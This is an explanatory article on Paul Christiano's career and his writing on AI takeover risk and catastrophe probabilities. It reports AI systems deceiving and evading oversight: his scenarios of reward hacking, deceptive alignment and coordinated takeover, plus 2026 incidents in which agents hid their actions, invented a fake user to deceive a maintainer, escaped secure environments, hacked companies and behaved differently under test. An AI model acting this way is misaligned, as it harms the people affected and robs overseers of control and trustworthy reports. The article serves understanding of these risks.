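# Paul Christiano's writing on the probability of AI catastrophe and on responsible scaling policies

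## Who is Paul Christiano, and which writings are at issue?

Paul Christiano is an American AI researcher who works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train modern chatbots. He led alignment research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until early 2021. He then founded a research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and later ran safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

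Alongside his technical work, Christiano has written and spoken for years about how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe and what AI companies should promise in advance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023) as the person AI labs and governments go to for advice on their safety plans.

### Some terms

Christiano uses "alignment" to describe only what a system is trying to do, so an aligned system can still make mistakes or serve a user whose purposes are bad. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says alignment is difficult because machine-learning systems can behave as though they had goals, but people find it hard to understand or control those goals. Developers adjust a vast number of a model's internal values until its outputs score well, but they cannot tell from a good score why the model produced an output. ARC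 aims for what it calls intent alignment, in which a model is helpful and honest rather than manipulative or deceptive.

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human values govern the world and humans cannot stop them. A takeover need not kill anyone, so its probability is distinct from extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is the chance that humanity's future is permanently ruined, whether or not people die. Much confusion about Christiano's views comes from readers mistaking his estimate of one of these probabilities for an estimate of another.

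A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Christiano has had formal ties to two of these three.

### Career

Christiano has a degree in mathematics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, where he was in the theory group. He finished the doctorate in 2017 and began leading alignment research at OpenAI that year. In June 2017 he and his co-authors published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the paper from which present-day RLHF developed.

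The paper addresses a practical problem. In reinforcement learning a system learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. Somebody has to supply the reward. In a video game the score will do, but nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a polite answer. The 2017 method replaces the formula with people's judgements, in a loop:

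1. The system attempts its task, and a person watches two short clips of what it did and picks the better one.
2. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each clip a score, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more confidently it predicts which clip the person will choose.
3. The system trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. It then produces new clips for people to compare, and the reward model improves in turn.

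In the middle step, if the reward model gives clip A the score *a* and clip B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The reward model makes the method affordable because it can score far more behaviour than any person could watch. The paper estimates that 5,000 human comparisons took roughly five hours of labour, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. It tests the method on simulated robots and Atari games. To apply the method to a language model, developers show people two answers to the same request instead of two clips. Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, which did early work of this kind. ChatGPT, which made the technique famous, came out in November 2022, almost two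 years after he left.

Sources differ in how much credit they give Christiano for RLHF. Patel has credited him with inventing it. METR, on its page *Paul Christiano*, says he led the research for the 2017 paper, while the OpenAI Foundation more cautiously credits him with "foundational work". "Co-inventor" seems about right, since the paper had several authors and cites earlier research on learning from human preferences, some of it from 2012 or before.

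RLHF works only to the extent that people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and much of Christiano's other research at OpenAI concerned tasks where they can't. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who should find flaws easier to spot once an opponent has pointed them out. In another, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants, and combines their answers into training data for the next model.

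Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on 27 April, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. At first he was its only member. ARC's early work was almost entirely theoretical, and its method was unusual for the field. ARC says its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can tell a plausible story about how it eventually breaks down, so they can discard most ideas without building anything. It acknowledges that this method may miss approaches that would have worked on realistic models.

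ARC also tested existing models for dangerous abilities, through a project called ARC Evals. Beth Barnes ran the project with a small team of employees and contractors, and Christiano advised it together with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to an early version of the project's website, the team was considering safety standards for AI companies but had not decided whether to set any. In December 2023 the project became an independent nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Christiano was a technical adviser to METR and a member of its board, but he is no longer affiliated with it.

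On 16 April 2024, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that hosts the institute, announced the appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists his main duty as designing and running tests of frontier AI models, mainly for capabilities relevant to national security. He was also to advise on how to conduct such tests and reduce any risks identified.

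The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and Christiano stayed on. On his website, he describes himself as the institute's former technical lead under both names and a current technical adviser to CAISI. He moved from leading to advising when he rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still small, listing five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who is also its president and one of its three board members. It now works on explaining mechanistically why neural networks behave as they do. Researchers can measure a language model's success rate on a thousand mathematics problems by counting how many it solves, but they can't yet derive that rate from the arithmetic inside the model. ARC wants to make this possible because a researcher who knew why a model behaved well in training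 could also predict where it would stop behaving well.

On 9 September 2026 Christiano announced that he was joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to the Foundation, he is a full member of its board but only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), reported a broader role, as a director of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The Foundation controls the company and owns a large share of it. Christiano also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs and which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. He therefore influences the company mainly through the Foundation and this committee.

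### The texts

Most of Christiano's writing on catastrophe and company policy consists of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where alignment researchers publish informally and argue in the comments. The rest is a newsletter post, a public lecture event and podcast interviews. None of it went through peer review, and he hedges a good deal. These are the main texts:

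- June 2022, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*: a point-by-point reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone.
- January 2023, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*: an assessment of whether his own best-known work did more good than harm, given that it also made AI more useful and more profitable.
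- April 2023, *My views on "doom"*: a short post that gives separate probabilities for several bad outcomes.
- July 2023, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*: on whether people worried about AI should publish what current models can do.
- October 2023, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*: on the published policies in which a developer says which AI capabilities require which protective measures, and when it must stop if they are missing.
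- October 2023, the first interview with Patel: three hours of conversation on takeover, the pace of AI progress, company policies and ARC's research.
- 9 September 2026, Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026): his reasons for taking the seat, with a new assessment of the danger.
- November 2026, the Hinton Lectures: remarks at a public event in Toronto named after Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer.
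- 16 November 2026, a second interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*: about 100 minutes on the near-term risk and on what the companies should stop doing.

Nothing on this list dates from between October 2023 and September 2026. Christiano spent much of that time in government, and the most capable models changed greatly. The earlier and later texts therefore describe different technology and reflect different states of mind.

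### His ties to the organisations he writes about

Christiano has worked for, advised or helped govern many of the organisations he discusses in his essays. Critics bring this up, most recently over the OpenAI board seat.

Christiano's longest connection is with OpenAI. He worked there for about four years and now helps oversee its safety practices. In the September statement, he wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising those practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify. Patel noted that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen in the November interview.

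He has also had a formal role at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. By October 2023 he was a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trust was due to gain the power to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Patel brought up this role and asked what kind of AI he would be content to see Anthropic hand the future to. Christiano answered that neither he nor Anthropic should make that decision. He left the trust in April 2024, when he took the government post.

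The timing matters most for the essay on responsible scaling policies, because Christiano was arguing for a project he had helped to build. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and his essay supporting the idea followed a month later, while he was an Anthropic trustee. He also still headed ARC, whose evaluations team was promoting these policies to developers and stood to do some of the testing they called for. Patel described him at the time as leading the push to get companies to adopt them. His involvement does not make the essay's reasoning wrong.

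Christiano's work is funded partly by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It had given ARC more than $260,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. A separate EA Forum profile lists Christiano as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, as well as a board member of the research nonprofit Ought and a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

He now holds both his government role, as a senior technical adviser, and the OpenAI seat. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in the government role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company built the model. The recusal is broad because testing frontier models was the main task the government gave him in 2024.

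## How does he think an AI takeover could come about?

On the first evening of the Hinton Lectures, in November 2026, Christiano told a Toronto audience that anyone who tried to stop the AI systems after a takeover would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after, as Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026).

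Christiano's account goes back to 2019. He describes how developers could train AI systems on results they can measure, while success on those measures gradually diverges from what people want. A system that pursues the measure, or that pursues influence for some other purpose, does best by behaving well while people can still correct it. People therefore give it more work, until they can no longer take the work back. They then lose control, either so slowly that nobody can say when it happened, or suddenly, when many systems fail at once.

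### Training rewards what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, Christiano rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His argument starts from the difficulty of using trial and error when results can't be measured quickly. A campaign that wants Bob's vote can try many messages and keep the ones that work. A friend who wants to help Bob work out whether the candidate deserves his vote can't do this, because the friend has no quick way to measure whether the help was any good.

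Christiano listed other pairs of an easily measured goal and what people actually want: lowering reported crime versus preventing crime, raising people's stated satisfaction with life versus helping them live well, and growing rich on paper versus having real control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expected it to widen the gap within each pair. A police force, for example, could reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its failures. At first people would notice such abuses and improve the measure. Later, improving it would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would leave that work to more trial and error, aimed at another easily measured target.

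RLHF has the same limit, since it favours answers that look good to people, whether or not they are good. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto, described RLHF as a temporary band-aid for alignment, not a cure.

### The employee who wants a good review

Christiano gave an everyday example in a December 2021 interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP. An employee who doesn't care about the employer at all and wants only good performance reviews can still be very useful, because doing the job is usually the easiest way to get a good review, although faking the numbers is occasionally easier.

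Some invented figures show what happens next. Suppose a faked sales report earns the employee a $1,000 bonus if nobody notices and costs $4,000 if the manager finds out. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the average gain from faking is

1,000 × (1 − *p*) − 4,000 × *p* = 1,000 − 5,000*p* dollars,

which is positive whenever *p* is below 20%. A manager who checks only the current week catches 10% of fakes, so each one is worth $500 on average. The manager then starts looking back over the whole month and catches half of them. Each fake now loses $1,500 on average, and the employee stops.

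The manager has solved the problem and can point to a clean record, but an honest employee would have produced the same record. This employee still wants only the review. A subtler fraud with a 2% chance of discovery would bring in $900 on average, and the employee would commit it given the chance.

Christiano expects developers to treat AI systems much as this manager treats the employee. Whenever a system does something bad to get a good score, they can judge it over a longer period or check it more thoroughly. He told Filan that this works against every problem seen so far. The problems that remain are always new kinds that play out over a longer time or are more elaborate. In the worst of them, the systems take control of the review process from humans to guarantee themselves good reviews forever.

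Filan asked why people would be so transparently silly as to apply a fix that doesn't prevent the catastrophic case. Christiano doubted that it would look silly. He argued that if an employee has never done anything wrong, and any serious wrongdoing would surely come to light within five years, it is a hard empirical question whether a disaster is still possible. He also thought that society copes better with a danger when someone can say what to do about it. In this case the only request might be to use less AI, which would be very expensive, and every company could answer that if it did so, a less careful rival would take its place.

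### Behaving well while people are watching

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) describes two kinds of misaligned system that could still have no recorded misbehavior. One pursues reward itself, like the employee, and will tamper with the measurement if that is the best way to get a high score, which researchers call reward hacking. The other has an unrelated goal and performs well in training because doing so brings it power it can use later, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

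In *What failure looks like*, Christiano had described the second kind as "influence-seeking" behaviour and given reasons for and against expecting it. Influence helps with almost any goal, whereas the goal developers intend is a single narrow target, so a search through many capable systems might turn up influence-seekers more often than systems that simply do as people wish. But training changes a system in small steps, so a system might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He did not know how often influence-seekers would appear. He found it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that developers would get them almost every time even after a serious effort to avoid them.

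When developers penalise the bad behaviour they catch, the system may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave only where they won't notice, since either would avoid the penalty. Christiano told the researchers that he did not know which of these training would produce, and the rest of his story depends on the answer. If penalties reliably teach honesty, longer and stricter reviews solve the problem, and the employee is a bad analogy.

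An audience member asked whether a system could avoid the difficulty by remaining unsure what people want and treating each human reaction as evidence, so that it would gain nothing by forcing a good score. Christiano was interested in this kind of training method. He replied that success would depend on the system's starting assumptions and its rule for counting people's reactions as evidence.

In 2023 he called both failure modes plausible, but said experience might show the whole talk to be crazy. He thought that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably arrive in advance.

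### Handing over the work

Christiano answered Filan by asking him to imagine ten bad employees for every human being, rather than the few dishonest ones a country can survive. In a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, the systems would do nearly all the work that matters, including most military work. He thought that if the systems wanted something different from what people want, the larger group would probably get its way.

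Christiano thought people would find it hard to take the work back from AI systems once they saw that things were going badly. They would have nobody nearly as efficient to give it to, and by the time they discovered the problem, the systems might already control the means people could have used to choose a replacement.

In the 2023 talk, Christiano describes this world in more detail. AI systems write most code, run factories and data centres, manage investments and would fight any war. They also do most of the checking of other AI systems, because human checkers are too slow. Since few people understand the decisions, developers train the systems more and more on results, which is where the argument began. Christiano did not think such a world was bad in itself. Even in the futures he hopes for, AI systems acting together could overpower humanity, but people wait to reach that point until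 they have good reason to be confident that the systems would not try.

His fullest scenario is *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from April 2021. Automated companies build factories that mostly make parts for other factories, and people judge the results by their bank balances and by the absence of bad news. In early scandals, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. People respond sensibly by penalising any fraud that later comes to light, auditing the auditors, and installing many more sensors and cameras, after which the frauds stop.

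Meanwhile the economy grows too complicated for anyone to follow. People could still shut it all down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and most people are healthier and better housed than ever. Some people ask AI systems to look for signs of danger. Those systems always find something alarming, and since nobody can tell a real alarm from a false one, people stop listening. Eventually the systems for detecting trouble fail completely without any report showing it, and by then humans are dead or powerless.

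The word "outer" in the title refers to the training objective. Every system in the story pursues exactly what its training rewarded, which is making things look good to people, and that objective causes the disaster. Christiano considered this one of the less realistic features of the story. He also warned that he had made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He suspected that a real failure would be messier and start earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere and the institutions that should correct it breaking down. So the story is a test of the claim that a society can patch every fault it finds and still lose control, rather than a forecast.

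### A whimper or a bang

*What failure looks like* describes two endings. In the one Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", human reasoning gradually loses its influence over events. People's intentions have less effect each year as they compete with manipulation that constantly improves through trial and error. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People do get richer for a while, and the forces taking control from them resemble familiar ones, such as corporate lobbying. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind the others.

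In the interview with Filan, he still described the gradual ending as his default picture. He compared humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving instructions to subordinates, never sees anything happen and can't find out whom to hold responsible. He expected this ending to be quiet because he did not think people would resist very hard. If they did resist, he thought violent conflict could follow.

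In "Going out with a bang", Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence. They behave well because it benefits them, but it does so only while people can punish them and recover from any damage they do. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. The systems then have more to gain from the aftermath of such a failure than from continued good behaviour. Christiano expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would be hardest. A few systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and human panic makes everything worse. Alternatively, nothing visible happens, and leaders discover that the institutions they command have stopped following orders.

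The "bang" scenario requires many AI systems to turn at about the same time, which is perhaps the hardest part to accept. Christiano does not assume that every system would join in. He told the researchers in 2023 that his argument applied to the most sophisticated AI systems, which developers had produced in a certain way. If the same kind of training gave all of these systems the same interest in escaping correction, they could all find the same moment favourable for acting.

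He expected few medium-sized failures that could serve as warnings. Society might not act until it had seen a clear, damaging failure, but if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

In the second Toronto lecture, he added that people might not agree on what they were facing. If a government took drastic steps to shut down AI systems, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or the technology companies had caused the crisis, and an AI system could add to the confusion, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026).

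### From the whole economy to a single company

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. This is true of the incentives but not of the setting. In Christiano's stories from 2019 and 2021, AI spreads through the whole economy before anything irreversible happens. By September 2026, he was most worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything. Most of this could happen inside one company. According to Patel's summary of the November interview, Christiano argued that humans might have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

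He had allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that if AI progressed fast enough, the same basic problems would arise within an AI lab instead of across the world. A company could then hand over its own research to AI in months, so the process would no longer need decades. That would also leave much less time to gather the experimental evidence he had counted on in 2023.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

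Some of that evidence now exists. In the September statement, where he put the risk of irreversible loss of control within a year at 4%, Christiano wrote that developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. He said it had long seemed possible in theory for such training to motivate agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. Recent incidents suggested to him that this was "not just a theoretical possibility". He did not say which incidents he meant.

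In Toronto, he described an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. To complete a challenge, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A human who maintained the software stood in its way. Field reports that the agent hid what it had done and invented another user to persuade the maintainer that its request was reasonable. The agent behaved like the employee, in that its task was scored and it treated a person as an obstacle to the score. One such run shows that a present-day agent can do this, but not how often agents do, or whether this one would have pursued anything beyond the task.

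A larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face case two weeks before Christiano's statement. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three authors, discussed it in an interview, *Ajeya Cotra*, which Patel (2026) introduces with the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The incident is most relevant to the step of the story that had looked weakest, in which several systems act together against the wishes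 of the people in charge. However, these agents came from one developer, and their covert cooperation was far more limited than a simultaneous failure across an economy.

Christiano also says that models already notice when someone is testing them. Gibbs reports that Christiano said in his third lecture that models adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. A good test result is then weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, for the same reason that the manager could learn little from the employee's clean record.

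### Could developers simply fix it?

One can read all these incidents as product defects. An agent exploits a loophole in its grading, engineers close it, and the next model is better. The state of existing models gives this view some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts on LessWrong as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average human, though he thought it a close call. He does not take the defect view himself, and in the same post he says he remains very worried about future models.

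Christiano accepts much of the defect view. His 2021 story includes successful repairs, and he told Patel in November 2026 that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He disagrees about what happens after that. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, which means relying on them before anyone knows how to make them reliable.

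To settle the matter, an experiment would have to show how a repaired model behaves when it is confident that nobody will ever check. If it stayed honest, the defect view would be much more plausible. Such experiments are hard to run on models that look for signs of a test, and good behaviour under observation fits equally well with Christiano's story and with a model that has simply learned to behave well. His claim about even odds is a judgement about systems that nobody has built yet.

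## What probabilities of catastrophe did he publish in 2023, and what do they measure?

Christiano published his fullest set of estimates on 27 April 2023, in the post *My views on "doom"*. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. The three outcomes overlap, so a reader can't add the figures together. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he gave each figure in answer to a different version of that question.

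### Dying, losing control and dying of something else

Christiano wrote that two distinctions often led to confusion about his views. One is between extinction risk and existential risk, which matters because he saw a good chance of a bad future in which people survive. He allowed that an AI takeover might not lead to a terrible world, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, and he expected that to turn out pretty badly on average.

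Christiano also distinguished between deaths from AI and deaths from other technology that AI helps bring about. AI might speed up the rest of technology so much that some other invention kills everyone a few years later. He wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", but they would come at about the same time, and he doubted that most people would find the difference comforting.

He also divided takeovers by who built the AI responsible. He gave 15% to a takeover by systems that humans build, including anything that happens before human mental work is basically obsolete. The other 7% covers futures in which those systems don't take over but build smarter AI, and a takeover happens later. Only the 15% had much to do with his job. He wrote that he was just someone who had thought about everything else a bit in passing. He advised readers not to defer to him on the 15%, and definitely not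 on the rest.

### The estimates and their sums

| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death for other reasons, 15% other irreversible mistakes |

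The last row includes the whole 22% for takeover but only 9 of the 20 points for mass death, because the other 11 points involve a takeover and are already in the 22%. Adding 22, 20 and 15 gives 57%, which counts those 11 points twice.

The figure of 15% appears in two rows by coincidence. In the last row it covers mistakes people might make while technology is changing very fast. Christiano's examples were driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments. None of these requires an AI system to disobey anyone. One commenter was surprised that he rated them nearly as likely as takeover, and suggested that they might be worth working on because so few people did. Another thought they would be harder to influence because they come later, when people already have an enormous amount of superhuman AI labour to help them.

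The remaining 54% includes futures that are bad but not irreversibly so. A commenter gave the example of an immortal dictator whom AI keeps in power for a thousand years, after which things improve.

### What a reader can and can't calculate

Other probabilities can be calculated from the ones Christiano published. He gave a 15% chance that the systems humans build take over and a 7% chance of a later takeover, so he expected roughly two-thirds of the takeover risk to come from the systems humans build. If those systems don't take over, the chance of a later takeover is 7 in 85, or about 8%. Most people die within ten years in about 43% (20 in 46) of the futures he counts as irreversibly damaged, and most are still alive after ten years in the rest.

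From the published numbers, we can conclude only that at least half of takeovers would eventually kill most people. The 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people is part of the 20%, which counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, whereas the 22% chance of a takeover has no time limit. One commenter supposed a further 3% chance of a takeover that kills most people after the ten years are up. The share would then be 14 in 22, or 64%.

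Another reader asked Christiano whether "further down the line" meant within the ten years. He replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within that period, but that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction. His reply reduces the ambiguity about timing but doesn't remove it, because a takeover in the ninth year could kill people in the twelfth.

The estimates do not include a probability of extinction either. Christiano told a commenter that "most humans" meant more than half, and that his probability of most humans dying was also close to the average fraction of humanity he expected to die. He labelled the 9% in the last sum "additional extinction probability". He later admitted he had been imprecise in treating the death of most people and the death of everyone as about equally likely.

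Christiano thought that whether people survived a takeover would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared about them even slightly. He found several reasons they might care plausible, including ordinary morality and the messy mixture of values that training might produce. He hadn't thought deeply about the question, because a world run by AI systems that care little about humans seemed bad to him whether or not people survived. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* later set out the considerations on each side. AI systems with complete power and no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. Systems that cared slightly might spare them, but killing many people could also make the takeover easier.

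### How much depends on people trying

Christiano told a commenter that these are "all-things-considered" estimates, so they already assume that people will do their best to prevent a catastrophe. If nobody tried to prevent a takeover, he would put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50% instead of 15%. If nobody ever tried, he expected a takeover to be quite likely eventually, perhaps 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

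He came up with these figures in reply to a commenter who put the chance of disaster above 95% if efforts to govern AI failed. Although the commenter assumed that governments and companies had tried and their measures had proved insufficient, while Christiano imagined that they hadn't tried, he thought the gap between 50% and 95% showed a real disagreement. He had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and the arguments that it would happen by default had not persuaded him. He thought companies might solve the problem because they wanted a good product and some of their employees were worried. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover figures.

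The estimates did not depend much on the alignment research then under way. When a commenter asked how much gloomier he would be if every alignment researcher quit, Christiano pointed to facts that nobody yet knew, such as whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI systems would be doing before they were able to take over.

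### From "10%" to "50/50"

Christiano wrote the post because some people had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast. People could misread an older figure of his, 10%, in a different way. It comes from *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Christiano said that failure to align AI was "like 10% doominess". When an interviewer asked what that meant, he explained that such failures would make the future 10% worse on average.

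The move from 10% in 2019 to 22% in 2023 doesn't show that Christiano had become twice as worried, because the first figure was an average loss of the future's value and the second was a chance of takeover. With invented figures, a 20% chance of a takeover that destroys half the future's value gives an average loss of 10%. In the 2019 interview Christiano thought that even unaligned AI was probably not that bad, so the chance of a failure must have been higher than 10%. His 10% figure also excluded misuse and most of the other things people worry about.

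In 2019 Christiano explained why his number wasn't higher. He argued that very few problems can each eliminate a tenth of the future, because a hundred of them would leave almost nothing (0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003). He also saw several ways for things to turn out well. There might be no real problem, although he put the odds at two to one that there was. If there was, people might cope with it as it arose, solve it on paper in advance, or decline to build the dangerous system. If we assume, for illustration, that each of those three had an even chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be ⅔ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 8%. Christiano warned that such chances are not independent, because a society incompetent enough to fail at one would probably fail at the others too. But partial success at several of them might be enough.

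By March 2023, the writer Scott Alexander had published a different figure for Christiano, 10–20%, in an essay that SSC Podcast (2023) carried as audio. Other estimates on Alexander's list ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Yudkowsky.

The podcast that caused the trouble was Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), dated 22 April. Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and overall perhaps a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, as quoted in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023). The first figure is close to the post's 11% for mass death through takeover. The second is close to its 46%, although the 46% covers a period that starts when AI makes human labour obsolete.

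Listeners usually took away only one of the two numbers. Hoffman announced the Bankless episode in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* and mentioned only the 10–20%. On 25 April, someone tweeted only the 50% and asked whether anyone should keep training smarter AI systems. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reproduces that tweet. Christiano published his clarification on 27 April.

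Newspapers then picked up the interview. On 3 May, The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* reported that Christiano saw a significant chance of the technology destroying humanity. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* took its headline from the same interview. A remark in The Independent's article explains the difference between the two percentages. Christiano expected the transition from important AI to runaway change to take about a year, so many things might "feel like AI problems because they happen very shortly after you build AI". According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he offered this as a milder view than that of Yudkowsky, who expected an extremely fast transformation.

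The Independent reported Christiano's probability of lasting damage of any kind as a probability of human destruction. His post put the probability of most people dying at 20%, less than half as high. Despite the correction, The Daily Beast described him in March 2024 as predicting a 50/50 chance that AI would wipe out humanity, and SiliconANGLE (2024) repeated the 50/50 remark a month later, when he joined the AI Safety Institute.

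### Fifteen per cent by 2030, for a Dyson sphere

None of the probabilities in the post has a calendar date, unlike the one-year estimates he gave in 2026. The ten years begin whenever somebody builds powerful AI, and he doesn't estimate in the post when that will be.

In October 2023, Patel asked Christiano when AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures most of its energy. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He took a Dyson sphere to mean something like a billion times more energy than all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and found it a slightly odd test of AI because it also depends on a great deal of physical industry. Patel's summary of the episode lists the two percentages without mentioning the sphere.

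This is a much later milestone than AI that can do people's jobs. Christiano thought that reaching it by 2030 would probably require AI to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview. His probability that AI could do people's jobs by 2030 must therefore have been higher than 15%, though he did not give a figure.

He based his doubts about the near term on two rough guesses about a system trained with around 100,000 times GPT-4's effective computing power, meaning the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. He gave the system about a 50% chance of being smart enough to replace human workers, and another 50% chance of being usable without a great deal of extra work, such as collecting data on each job and changing how offices operate. Together these give it about a 25% chance of meeting both conditions, before allowing for a deliberate or accidental slowdown.

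While explaining this to Patel, he noticed that his guesses implied something like 60% by 2040, not 40%, and said he had no idea which figure he would endorse on reflection. The 40% was at least six months old and probably dated from before ChatGPT or GPT-4. Multiplying it by the 22% would not give the chance of takeover by 2040, because the two figures concern different milestones and the 22% already accounts for the possibility that powerful AI never arrives.

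### Other estimates from the comments

Two commenters replied to the post with figures of their own. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, began by setting aside 33% for futures that wouldn't fit any of his categories. Within the rest he gave misuse of AI, such as new weapons, a 10% chance of being existentially bad. If that didn't happen, he thought it 60% likely that people would solve alignment before an AI could take over the world, and 40% likely that the takeover would come first. Multiplying these out gives his totals:

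- takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 24%
- takeover or catastrophic misuse: 24% + (0.67 × 0.10) = 31%
- things turn out fine: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 36%

In about half of his takeover scenarios many people went on to live reasonable lives.

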